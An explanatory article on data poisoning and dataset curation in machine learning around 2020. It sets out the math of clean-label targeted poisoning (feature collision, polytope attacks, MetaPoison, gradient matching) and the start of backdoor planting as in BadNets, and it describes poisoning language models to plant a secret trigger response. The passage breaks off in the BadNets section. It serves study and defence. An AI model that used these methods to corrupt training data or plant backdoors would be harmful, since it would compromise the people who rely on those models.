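# Dataset poisoning, curation and security in machine learning around 2020

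## Why was training data seen as a security problem in 2020?

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that a machine-learning model behaves as an attacker wants. Dataset curation means choosing, labelling, checking, filtering and documenting the examples a model learns from. Around 2020, researchers began to treat the two as one subject. Many models were trained on millions of items scraped automatically from the web, too many for any expert to check. Such a dataset may contain mistakes, insults and private photographs, as well as examples that an attacker planted.

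### How a model learns from examples

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "dog". To train it, a developer collects examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, and picks a loss function $L$, which gives a large number when the model's answer is far from the label and a small one when it is close. Training then repeats one operation, the gradient step:

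$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step against it makes the loss fall. (In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples rather than all $n$.)

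Each example contributes one term to the training loss and so pulls the parameters slightly in its own direction. This matters for security because anyone who controls a few examples controls their terms, and the calculation is the same whether or not those examples are legitimate.

Most models in this research are neural networks, which convert each input into features, the numbers that represent it inside the model, before giving an answer. Two pictures with similar features tend to get the same label even if they look quite different to a person, and several attacks exploit this mismatch. Developers judge the finished model by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. High test accuracy means that the model does well on ordinary inputs, but it is little evidence of how the model handles kinds of input missing from the test set. An attacker who wants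 only one particular failure can therefore cause it with almost no change in test accuracy.

Training datasets were once small enough to check by eye. Prabhu and Birhane note in *Large image datasets* (2020) that researchers used to train image classifiers on collections such as CalTech101, with 9,000 pictures, or SUN, with 131,000. ImageNet, which replaced them as the standard, has over 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman collected 79,302,017 pictures from the internet for *80 million tiny images*, each loosely labelled with one of 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. Viewing them all at one per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take eleven years.

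In mid-2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) withdrew the Tiny Images dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that Prabhu and Birhane had found racial and misogynistic slurs among its categories. Closer scrutiny also turned up pornographic pictures of people who had not consented. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), MIT attributed the slurs to automated collection and conceded that manual inspection could not guarantee a clean dataset, because there were so many pictures and each was only 32 by 32 pixels. There was no known attack on Tiny Images, but a collection process that accepted slurs as category names would probably not have stopped someone who set out to corrupt the data.

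### Who can tamper with data, and to what end

An outsider can post corrupted data on the web and wait for a scraper, a program that downloads pages in bulk, to pick it up. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the survey that set out the field's open problems, calls this passive manipulation. In active manipulation, the outsider can send data directly to the system that collects it, as any user of a chatbot or a spam filter can. Passive manipulation gives the outsider less control, because a person who posts a picture cannot be sure that a scraper will take it or what label it will get.

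Labellers can also corrupt a dataset by switching labels, without changing any images or text. Most of the backdoor attacks that Goldblum and colleagues reviewed needed mislabelled examples, and therefore some control over the labelling. Clean-label attacks do not need that control, because their poisons (training examples that the attacker has altered or inserted) still look correctly labelled to a human inspector. Suppliers have the most control. A company that downloads a ready-made dataset also gets whatever its maker put in, and a company that downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect.

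Attackers' aims vary as much as their access. The table lists the three main aims of poisoning and, for comparison, evasion, which is an attack on a trained model.

| Attack | Alters training data | Alters the input in use | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | Yes | No | More errors on inputs of all kinds |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | A wrong answer on one chosen input, the target |
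| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, by adding a trigger | The attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present |
| Evasion | No | Yes | A wrong answer on the altered input |

A trigger is a pattern such as a patch in an image or a phrase in a text. As an example of targeted poisoning, Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes one digit spoken by one person. The distinction between poisoning and evasion predates the work on neural networks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) already treats poisoning as an attack that leaves the test data unchanged. Backdoors do not fit neatly into either category, because the attacker has to act on both the training data and the input.

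### Spam filters, digits and Tay

Spam filters were an obvious early victim. They retrain on incoming mail, and anybody can send mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw spam score from simple counts:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

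Here $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter smooths the word scores and combines the most significant ones into one score for the whole message. It labels the message as spam if this score is above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it is between 0.15 and 0.9.

The attacker sends messages filled with ordinary English words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. For example, a word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. The scores of common words rise less, but a dictionary contains many uncommon words.

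In the experiments, 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this figure of 1% somewhat understates the size of the attack, because each message contained an entire word list. Just 204 of these messages held more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset. They also tried a less conspicuous attack, meant to block a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam full of words the bid would probably contain. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed how it classified 60% of the 20 targeted messages.

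Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, replaced bulk with calculation. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and then shifts its pixel values little by little so as to maximise the loss on a separate validation set:

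$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $x_c$ is the poison and $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with it. After each shift, the attacker recomputes the classifier. The method uses the same calculus as training, but the attacker changes the data to raise the loss, whereas the developer changes the parameters to lower it.

Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers to tell one handwritten digit from another (7 from 1, 9 from 8, 4 from 0). In the runs they show, a single poisoned training image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a randomly chosen image with the wrong label did. However, the training set held only 100 images and the attacker knew all of them, an assumption they call generally unrealistic. The result is best read as a worst case, which is how they present it. Their point about access has held up better. An attacker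 can rarely edit an existing database but can often add data to a future one, for instance where security companies collect malware samples from the open internet.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within a day, after it had begun to post racist and sexist messages. It also denied the Holocaust, according to *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016). *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) still describes Tay as a bot that retrained itself on users' abusive tweets, but the public evidence for that is thin. Microsoft apologised but did not specify the oversight behind the failure, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). A bot that merely echoed recent messages could have produced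 the same tweets with no change to its parameters, and that would not be poisoning in the strict sense.

### What companies feared

Companies drew a lesson from Tay, whatever happened inside it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to a developer who led model building and a person responsible for security. They asked which of eleven attacks would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 answers. Model stealing, the copying of a model through its outputs, had 6. Backdoored models and model inversion, the reconstruction of private training data, had 4 each, and evasion in its usual digital form had 2. One financial technology company, which used machine learning to suggest products to its customers, mentioned Tay.

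Goldblum and colleagues cite this as evidence that organisations are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks, but a difference of ten answers to six is weak support for that claim. The published counts also add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. Kumar and colleagues note that their sample included no startups and few organisations outside the United States and Europe, and that it over-represented security-sensitive fields.

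The interviews recorded worries rather than incidents. Only 5 of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst called the subject "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. The more solid finding may be how unprepared the organisations were, as 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine-learning systems at all.

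Better evidence on incidents came later. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that both poisoning and evasion occurred in practice, but that respondents worried more about ordinary security problems such as access control and botnets.

Kumar and colleagues had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, modelled on the one security analysts already used for conventional software. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the older catalogue, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with contributions from 11 organisations. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over the previous four years.

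### The workshop of December 2020

*Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), a workshop held online on 26 April at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), was mainly about security and privacy. Its call for papers listed training-time attacks as one of a dozen topics, and Timnit Gebru spoke about what data collectors could learn from archives.

Six months later, the Data Excellence Workshop's *DEW2020* (2020) addressed the quality of human-labelled data, though its call for papers did not mention attackers. The organisers argued that the rush for speed, scale and low cost had led to the neglect of maintainability, reliability, validity and fidelity. They wanted data work to adopt practices that software engineering had developed over decades, such as systematic review and clear ownership.

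NeurIPS's *Workshop on Dataset Curation and Security*, on 11 December 2020, put the two concerns on one programme. NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences in machine learning. Five of the nine organisers worked at the University of Maryland: Michael Curry, John Dickerson, Micah Goldblum, Tom Goldstein and Avi Schwarzschild. The others were Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM, Yonatan Bisk of Carnegie Mellon University, Avrim Blum of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Bo Li of the University of Illinois. They started from the observation that deep networks often rely on datasets "too large and unwieldy for domain experts to curate them by hand", and they named four areas:

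- data harvesting, the creation and labelling of massive datasets
- data security, the protection of datasets against poisoning and backdoors
- policy, security and privacy, which took in the social, ethical and regulatory side of collecting data
- data bias, the path from a biased dataset to a model that harms members of certain groups

The six invited speakers were equally varied. Aleksander Mądry asked what models really learn from their benchmarks, and Robert Nowak spoke on active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples most useful for a human to label. Liz O'Sullivan's talk was titled "Don't Steal Data". The other speakers were Dawn Song, Yejin Choi and Darrell West, a policy scholar at the Brookings Institution.

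Among the accepted papers, *Witches' Brew* presented a targeted poisoning attack, and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested published attacks under the same conditions. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin counted wrong labels in well-known test sets. Other papers covered gender bias in language models, labels that summarise a dataset's contents for users, and a new video dataset for detecting falls. A few used attack methods to protect people. LowKey, for example, alters a person's photographs so that commercial face-recognition systems fail to match them.

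The survey by Goldblum and colleagues has nine authors, four of whom had organised the workshop and two more of whom, Song and Mądry, had spoken there. It covers the security half of the programme but little of the curation half. Goldblum and colleagues sort its 18 open problems into three groups, which they say reflect their own interests and experience.

Six concern attacks that alter only the training data. They mostly describe the attackers' difficulties, which matter when judging how serious the threat was in 2020. The most effective methods needed too much computation for industrial-sized datasets. Attackers generally had to know the whole dataset, and many poisons classed as clean-label were visibly corrupted. Attacks also tended to weaken when the victim's training settings differed from those in the original experiment.

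Five more problems concern backdoors. Existing attacks on pre-trained models failed when the victim retrained the entire model on a new task, and some triggers worked far better than others in the physical world.

The remaining seven problems concern defences. Researchers had tested defences mostly on image classifiers, often with the help of a clean dataset that a real defender might not have. Mathematical guarantees existed but were too weak to mean much for large, realistic systems. The hardest problem on the list may be detecting poisons that do not look unusual, because most detection methods began by looking for data that stood out from the rest.

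## How can altered training images change the answer on one chosen input?

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario in which a security system classifies pictures of luggage and an attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker cannot change the checkpoint's picture of the bag, but can get some pictures into the training set. The crude method would be to submit a photograph of the bag with the label "safe". This would probably work, because neural networks can fit almost any training data, but anyone who checked the labels could notice the error. Targeted clean-label poisoning aims for the same effect using pictures of other objects, all correctly labelled and only slightly altered.

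Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland and its collaborators developed most of these attacks between 2018 and 2020. The early versions worked only if the victim reused a network that the attacker already knew. By the end of 2020, newer versions could poison a network that the victim trained from random initial values.

### The attacker's problem contains the victim's

The attacker looks for changes $\Delta_i$ to some of the training images, such that a model trained on the result gives the target $x^t$ a false label $y^{\text{adv}}$:

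$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\bigl(f(x^t;\theta^*(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(f(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

The expression for $\theta^*$ describes ordinary training on the dataset, including the altered images. The attacker's loss is measured on the target after training. Researchers call this a two-level (or bilevel) problem because the attacker has to solve the victim's training problem to evaluate a set of changes.

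The attacker controls only a limited number or share of the training examples, called the poison budget, and $\Delta_i$ is zero for all the others. The perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8 allows a shift of about 3% of the range.

Biggio and colleagues could tackle such a problem directly for support vector machines. For a deep network, the attacker would need to know how changing a single pixel changes $\theta^*$. But training takes thousands of gradient steps to produce $\theta^*$, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced, so the calculation has to run backwards through all of them. Even for a toy model that classifies handwritten digits, the direct method would need terabytes of storage, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and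 colleagues, 2025).

Even with more storage, the attacker could not predict the victim's random starting parameters or the order in which the data is shuffled. Poisons that work perfectly in one training run may therefore have no effect in the next.

### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) avoided the two-level problem by choosing an easier victim, one that uses transfer learning to adapt a network already trained on other data. In the simplest case, the victim freezes the old network, uses it as a feature extractor, and trains only a new last layer. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model. This is plausible here because many developers reuse the same few public networks.

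The attacker picks a target $t$, say a picture of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should mistake it for, say a dog. The poison $p$ is the solution to

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features that the extractor computes from $x$. The feature term pulls the poison towards the fish as the network represents it. The pixel term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the poison looking like the dog. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step towards the fish's features and a small step back towards the dog's pixels.

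A labeller who sees the altered image will correctly mark it "dog". The victim model's last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space, and to fit the altered image, training has to turn that boundary until the image lies on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a public image network, with 900 dog images and 900 fish images as the clean training set. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poison image, and it succeeded every time. On average, accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points and the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees.

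The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The attack also failed once the victim retrained every layer. The test used a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target stayed where it was and the boundary hardly moved. The poison had exploited a flaw in how the network computed features, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired that flaw.

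Shafahi and colleagues got around this by blending a copy of the target into each base image at 30% opacity and using 50 poisons made from different bases. This raised the success rate to about 60% for one pair of classes (birds mistaken for dogs). The blending also weakens the claim that the attack is clean-label, since the target may be faintly visible in the poisoned images.

### Surrounding the target

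Feature collision requires the attacker to know the feature extractor, because a poison that matches the target's features in one network will usually not match them in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore dropped the exact-match requirement in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space.

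It relies on a simple piece of geometry. If all three corners of a triangle lie on one side of a straight line, so does every point inside the triangle. In the same way, if a linear classifier gives $k$ poisons the same label, it must also give that label to any point whose features are a weighted average of theirs. The attacker makes the poisons on $m$ stand-in networks, with feature extractors $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, and minimises

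$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\bigl\|\phi_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\bigr\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j}c_{ij}=1$$

over both the poisons $p_j$ and the weights $c_{ij}$, while keeping each poison within the perturbation bound. The target can then lie anywhere inside the region that the poisons enclose, which leaves more room for differences between the stand-ins and the victim's network.

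Zhu and colleagues used five poisoned ship images in a training set of 500 to make a network classify a frog image as a ship. The Convex Polytope attack succeeded in about half the cases or more against most victim networks, whereas feature collision never reached half. Again, this held only when the feature extractor was frozen, and success fell to almost zero when the victim retrained all layers. Surrounding the target with poisons in the feature spaces of several layers at once raised the success rate above 60%, provided that the substitute networks used to craft the poisons included the victim's type of network.

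Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that Convex Polytope stops improving once the target is barely inside the enclosed region, where a small difference between networks can push it out again. In *Bullseye Polytope*, they fixed every weight at $1/k$, which puts the target at the centre. This also removes the slowest part of the calculation, so making ten poisons took seven minutes instead of 603.

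All these attacks assume that the attacker has the exact picture the model will later classify, but a real camera will photograph the object from some other angle. Poisons made with several photographs of one object worked on about half of the new photographs of it.

Feature collision and both polytope attacks depend on a feature extractor that hardly changes after the attacker makes the poisons. A victim who trains from scratch has no such extractor. Geiping and colleagues later tested the feature-collision and Bullseye objectives against this kind of victim, within their own attack framework. Both succeeded less than 4% of the time on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network.

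### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the two-level problem and approximated it. Others had tried to differentiate through 60 to 200 training steps and had concluded that neural networks might simply resist poisoning better than other models. MetaPoison uses two:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,\Delta)$$

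$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\rho\,\nabla_\Delta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the victim's loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss on the target, and $\rho$ is the step size for changing the poisons. The attacker simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, computes the loss on the target, and works out how to change each pixel of the poisons to reduce that loss.

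Looking two steps ahead reveals little about a full training run, so the poisons have to work at every stage of it. MetaPoison averages the attacker's loss over 24 stand-in models, each at a different stage of training. Between updates of the poisons, every stand-in trains a little further, and any that finishes training restarts from new random weights. Poisons made on a single model fit it too closely and failed on others. Huang and colleagues suggest that the short look-ahead helps for a similar reason, since poisons made with the exact gradient for one run would also fit that run too closely.

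This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, or 500 images, it succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. In the models that Huang and colleagues visualised, the poisons' features did not collide with the target's, so the attack must work in some other way. They also ran a black-box test, in which the attacker does not know the victim's model, by uploading poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that does not reveal what kind of model it trains. The attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

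The drawback was the amount of computation. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU), which is tolerable for 32-by-32-pixel images. But each simulated step involves clean data as well as poisons. Geiping and colleagues put the total computation at about 8,900 epochs (passes through the whole dataset) of normal training. They estimated that ImageNet would take over 500 GPU days.

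### Matching gradients

*Witches' Brew* avoids simulating training. It starts from the crude attack of adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label. That example would influence training only through its gradient, so if correctly labelled poisons can produce a gradient in the same direction, the attacker doesn't need the mislabelled image.

The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, keeps its parameters $\theta$ fixed, and computes two gradients:

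$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta L\bigl(f(x^t;\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\bigr),\qquad g_{\text{poison}}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\bigl(f(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the $P$ poisons only. The attacker then adjusts their pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It compares only direction because the size of gradients varies so much during training that no set of poisons could match it throughout. The calculation does not use the clean data, which explains much of its speed. The attacker needs a trained network, which anyone can download for ImageNet, and the images that will be poisoned.

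Aligned gradients lower the attacker's loss for the same reason that training lowers the victim's. For a small step of size $\eta$ against a training gradient $g$,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $g$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and the loss falls. The step must not be too large, however. With $\Lambda$ for the fastest rate at which the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change, the proof by Geiping and colleagues requires

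$$\eta\,\Lambda<\beta\,\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g\|}$$

for some fixed $\beta$ below 1. If this holds at every step and the cosine stays above some positive number, the victim's training converges to a point where the attacker's loss no longer changes.

This guarantee is limited, because the loss need not be low at such a point. The proof also assumes that the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned throughout training, whereas the attack aligns only the poisons' gradient, at one setting of the parameters. The rest of the argument is empirical. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, and on average it stayed positive to the end. With clean data it started positive but turned negative, which means normal training was then pushing the target away from the false label.

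### A worked example

A classifier with only two features is enough to show the effect. Its score is $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and it answers "dog" if the score is positive and "otter" if it is negative. The probability that it assigns to "dog" is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. For an example with the label "dog", the loss is $-\log p$ and a gradient step is

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(1-p)\,x$$

The weights therefore move in the direction of the example's own features.

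The weights start at (0.5, −0.5), with $\eta=1$. The target is an otter with features (1, 2). Its score is −0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker controls one picture of a dog, with features (2, −1), and may change each feature by at most 1. Changing the dog to (3, 0) achieves the highest cosine similarity possible within that limit, 0.45. The table compares one training step on the clean dog with one on the poisoned dog.

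| | Clean dog | Poisoned dog |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Score before the step | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cosine similarity with the target's gradient | 0 | 0.45 |
| Weights after the step | (0.86, −0.68) | (1.05, −0.50) |
| Target's score after the step | −0.50 | +0.05 |
| Answer on the target | otter | dog |

Both dogs are correctly labeled, and the classifier scores them the same before the step, but only the poisoned dog changes the answer on the otter, reducing the attacker's loss from 0.97 to 0.67. In real training, the same step would probably include some clean otters, which would counteract the poison, so the attacker usually needs many poisoned images.

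In a linear classifier, gradients are proportional to features, so matching gradients means aligning the dog's features more closely with the otter's. A deep network's gradient has an entry for every parameter in every layer, so poisons can match it without sharing the target's features in the last layer, as happened in *Witches' Brew*.

### Augmentation, ImageNet and AutoML

Developers usually augment their data by randomly shifting, cropping and flipping each picture during training, which can spoil a finely tuned pattern of pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, the basic attack succeeded every time when the victim did not augment the data, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim did. Geiping and colleagues raised success against the augmenting victim to 91.25% by applying random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons while making them, and calculating each pixel's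 effect through those operations. The attack also runs from eight random starting sets of changes and keeps the resulting set with the best alignment.

In its main test, the attack poisoned ImageNet in less than four GPU hours. It altered 0.05% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 models trained from scratch. No earlier attack had succeeded against models trained from scratch on the full dataset.

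The 80% success rate rests on only ten pairs of target and false label, with one victim model for each, so it means eight successes. The budget is also larger than it looks, because all the poisons come from the class of the false label. Huang and colleagues had pointed out that with 1,000 classes of equal size, each class makes up only 0.1% of the data. To make an otter pass as a Labrador with a budget of 0.05%, an attacker would have to alter about half of the Labrador images in the dataset. A stranger who posts a few pictures online could not do that, though somebody who supplies or hosts the data could.

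Poisons succeeded less often when the attacker did not know the victim's network. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against the same type of network but only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Making the poisons on six networks of three types, including VGG11, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

Geiping and colleagues also tried Google Cloud AutoML, this time with ImageNet, a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32. They trained five models on one poisoned dataset. The attacker's label was among the top five answers for all five models, but came first for only one. The bound was also four times as large as in the main ImageNet result, which makes the changes easier for a person to notice.

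### Filters and private training

Filtering out outliers, the images whose features lie far from the rest of their class, barely worked against *Witches' Brew*. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 4%, or 2,000 images, a filter removed 500 images, of which 248 on average were poisons. The poisons made up 40% of a class of 5,000, so removing 500 images from that class at random would have caught about 200. When the filter removed 1,000 images, it caught 467 poisons, against an expected 400 by chance. The filter did poorly because the poisons were spread out in feature space much like clean images.

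Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the model, worked better. Private training adds random noise to the gradients, and enough noise masks the effect of the poisons, but it also masks much of what the model would learn from other images. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Geiping and colleagues concluded that the best protection was to secure the whole data pipeline. But they tested their attack only against existing defences, none of which had been designed to counter gradient matching.

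### Gradient-based poisoning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these attacks as test cases. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its three representative targeted attacks.

The biggest technical change came when Engstrom and colleagues found a way to approach the two-level problem by computing exact gradients through an entire training run. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few intermediate states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the run in exactly the same order. Its storage needs grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and it can handle models with billions of parameters.

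At first the exact gradients were useless, and often infinite, because a tiny change to the data could greatly change the course of ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues had to make training smoother, for example by widening the network and scaling down its final output. They then used the method for untargeted poisoning, rather than to change the answer on one chosen input, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%. The result suggests that attacks using the approximations of 2020 were much weaker than they could have been, though an attacker who cannot see the victim's training run would still have to work with a substitute for it.

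*Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) adapts gradient matching from image classifiers to image search, so that an ordinary query picture brings up malicious results. Its version matches the size of the gradients as well as their direction, and the attack succeeded more often.

Text is harder to poison this way than images, because a word can't be changed slightly as a pixel can. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to adjust the probability of each possible token (a word or piece of a word), then drew tokens from the resulting probabilities. They trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on data that contained these poisons. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although the secret appeared nowhere in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a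 dataset find out who had trained on it. Putting the secret directly into the data worked even better, but the model's developer could then filter it out of the answers.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned how researchers measure an attack's success. They ran gradient matching on 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, with each of the nine other classes as the false label, and trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack worked every time in 58.67% of combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

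Xu and colleagues could largely predict the difference without running any attack. They trained clean models and recorded how often the models classified each picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on pictures that the models classified inconsistently. On pictures classified consistently, the rate fell as low as 47.28% for some false labels. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2018, when their attack worked better on pictures of planes that the network was already unsure about.

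Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by the hardest targets. That makes sense when the attacker needs to get one particular bag through. But an attacker who would accept any of a hundred bags can choose the easiest, so the easiest targets are the ones that matter to a defender.

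## How is a backdoor planted through training data?

A backdoor can work on almost any input to which the attacker can add the trigger, while targeted poisoning works on one input, which the attacker has to choose before training.

### Why a network learns the trigger

In the basic method, the attacker takes pictures from various classes, pastes the trigger onto them and gives them all the same false label. The trigger looks the same every time and always comes with that label, so a network can learn it much more easily than the varied shapes and colours of a real object, without having to memorise each picture separately.

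A two-feature classifier like the one for dogs and otters shows this, with a positive score meaning "speed limit" and a negative one "stop sign". The feature $x_1$ measures how much the sign looks like a speed limit sign, and $x_2$ is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 otherwise. As before, an example labeled "speed limit" changes the sticker's weight $w_2$ by $\eta\,(1-p)\,x_2$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier already gives that label.

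The weights start at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, with $\eta=1$. The table shows the effect of three pictures that each have a sticker and the label "speed limit".

| Picture | $x_1$ | $p$ before the step | Change in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (wrong label) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Clear speed-limit sign | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Speed-limit sign that is hard to recognise | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The mislabelled stop sign changes the sticker's weight about twenty times as much as the clear speed-limit sign does. The classifier already labels the clear sign correctly, so it learns little from that example. Once $w_2$ is above 3, adding a sticker to a typical stop sign is enough to make the classifier label it as a speed-limit sign.

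The mislabelled picture also pushes $w_1$ the wrong way, but ordinary signs push it back. Ordinary signs do not push $w_2$, because their $x_2$ is 0. For the same reason, $w_2$ has no effect on a sign without a sticker, and accuracy on clean test pictures stays almost the same.

### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered developers who pay a contractor to train their network. The attacker is the contractor, who controls the whole training process but must deliver a network of the agreed design that passes the customer's accuracy test.

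Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and when the pixel was added, the network gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still worked when poisons made up 10% of the training data. In some runs, however, they had to adjust training settings such as the step size, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

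The second test used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues digitally pasted stickers about the size of a Post-it note onto the pictures as triggers.

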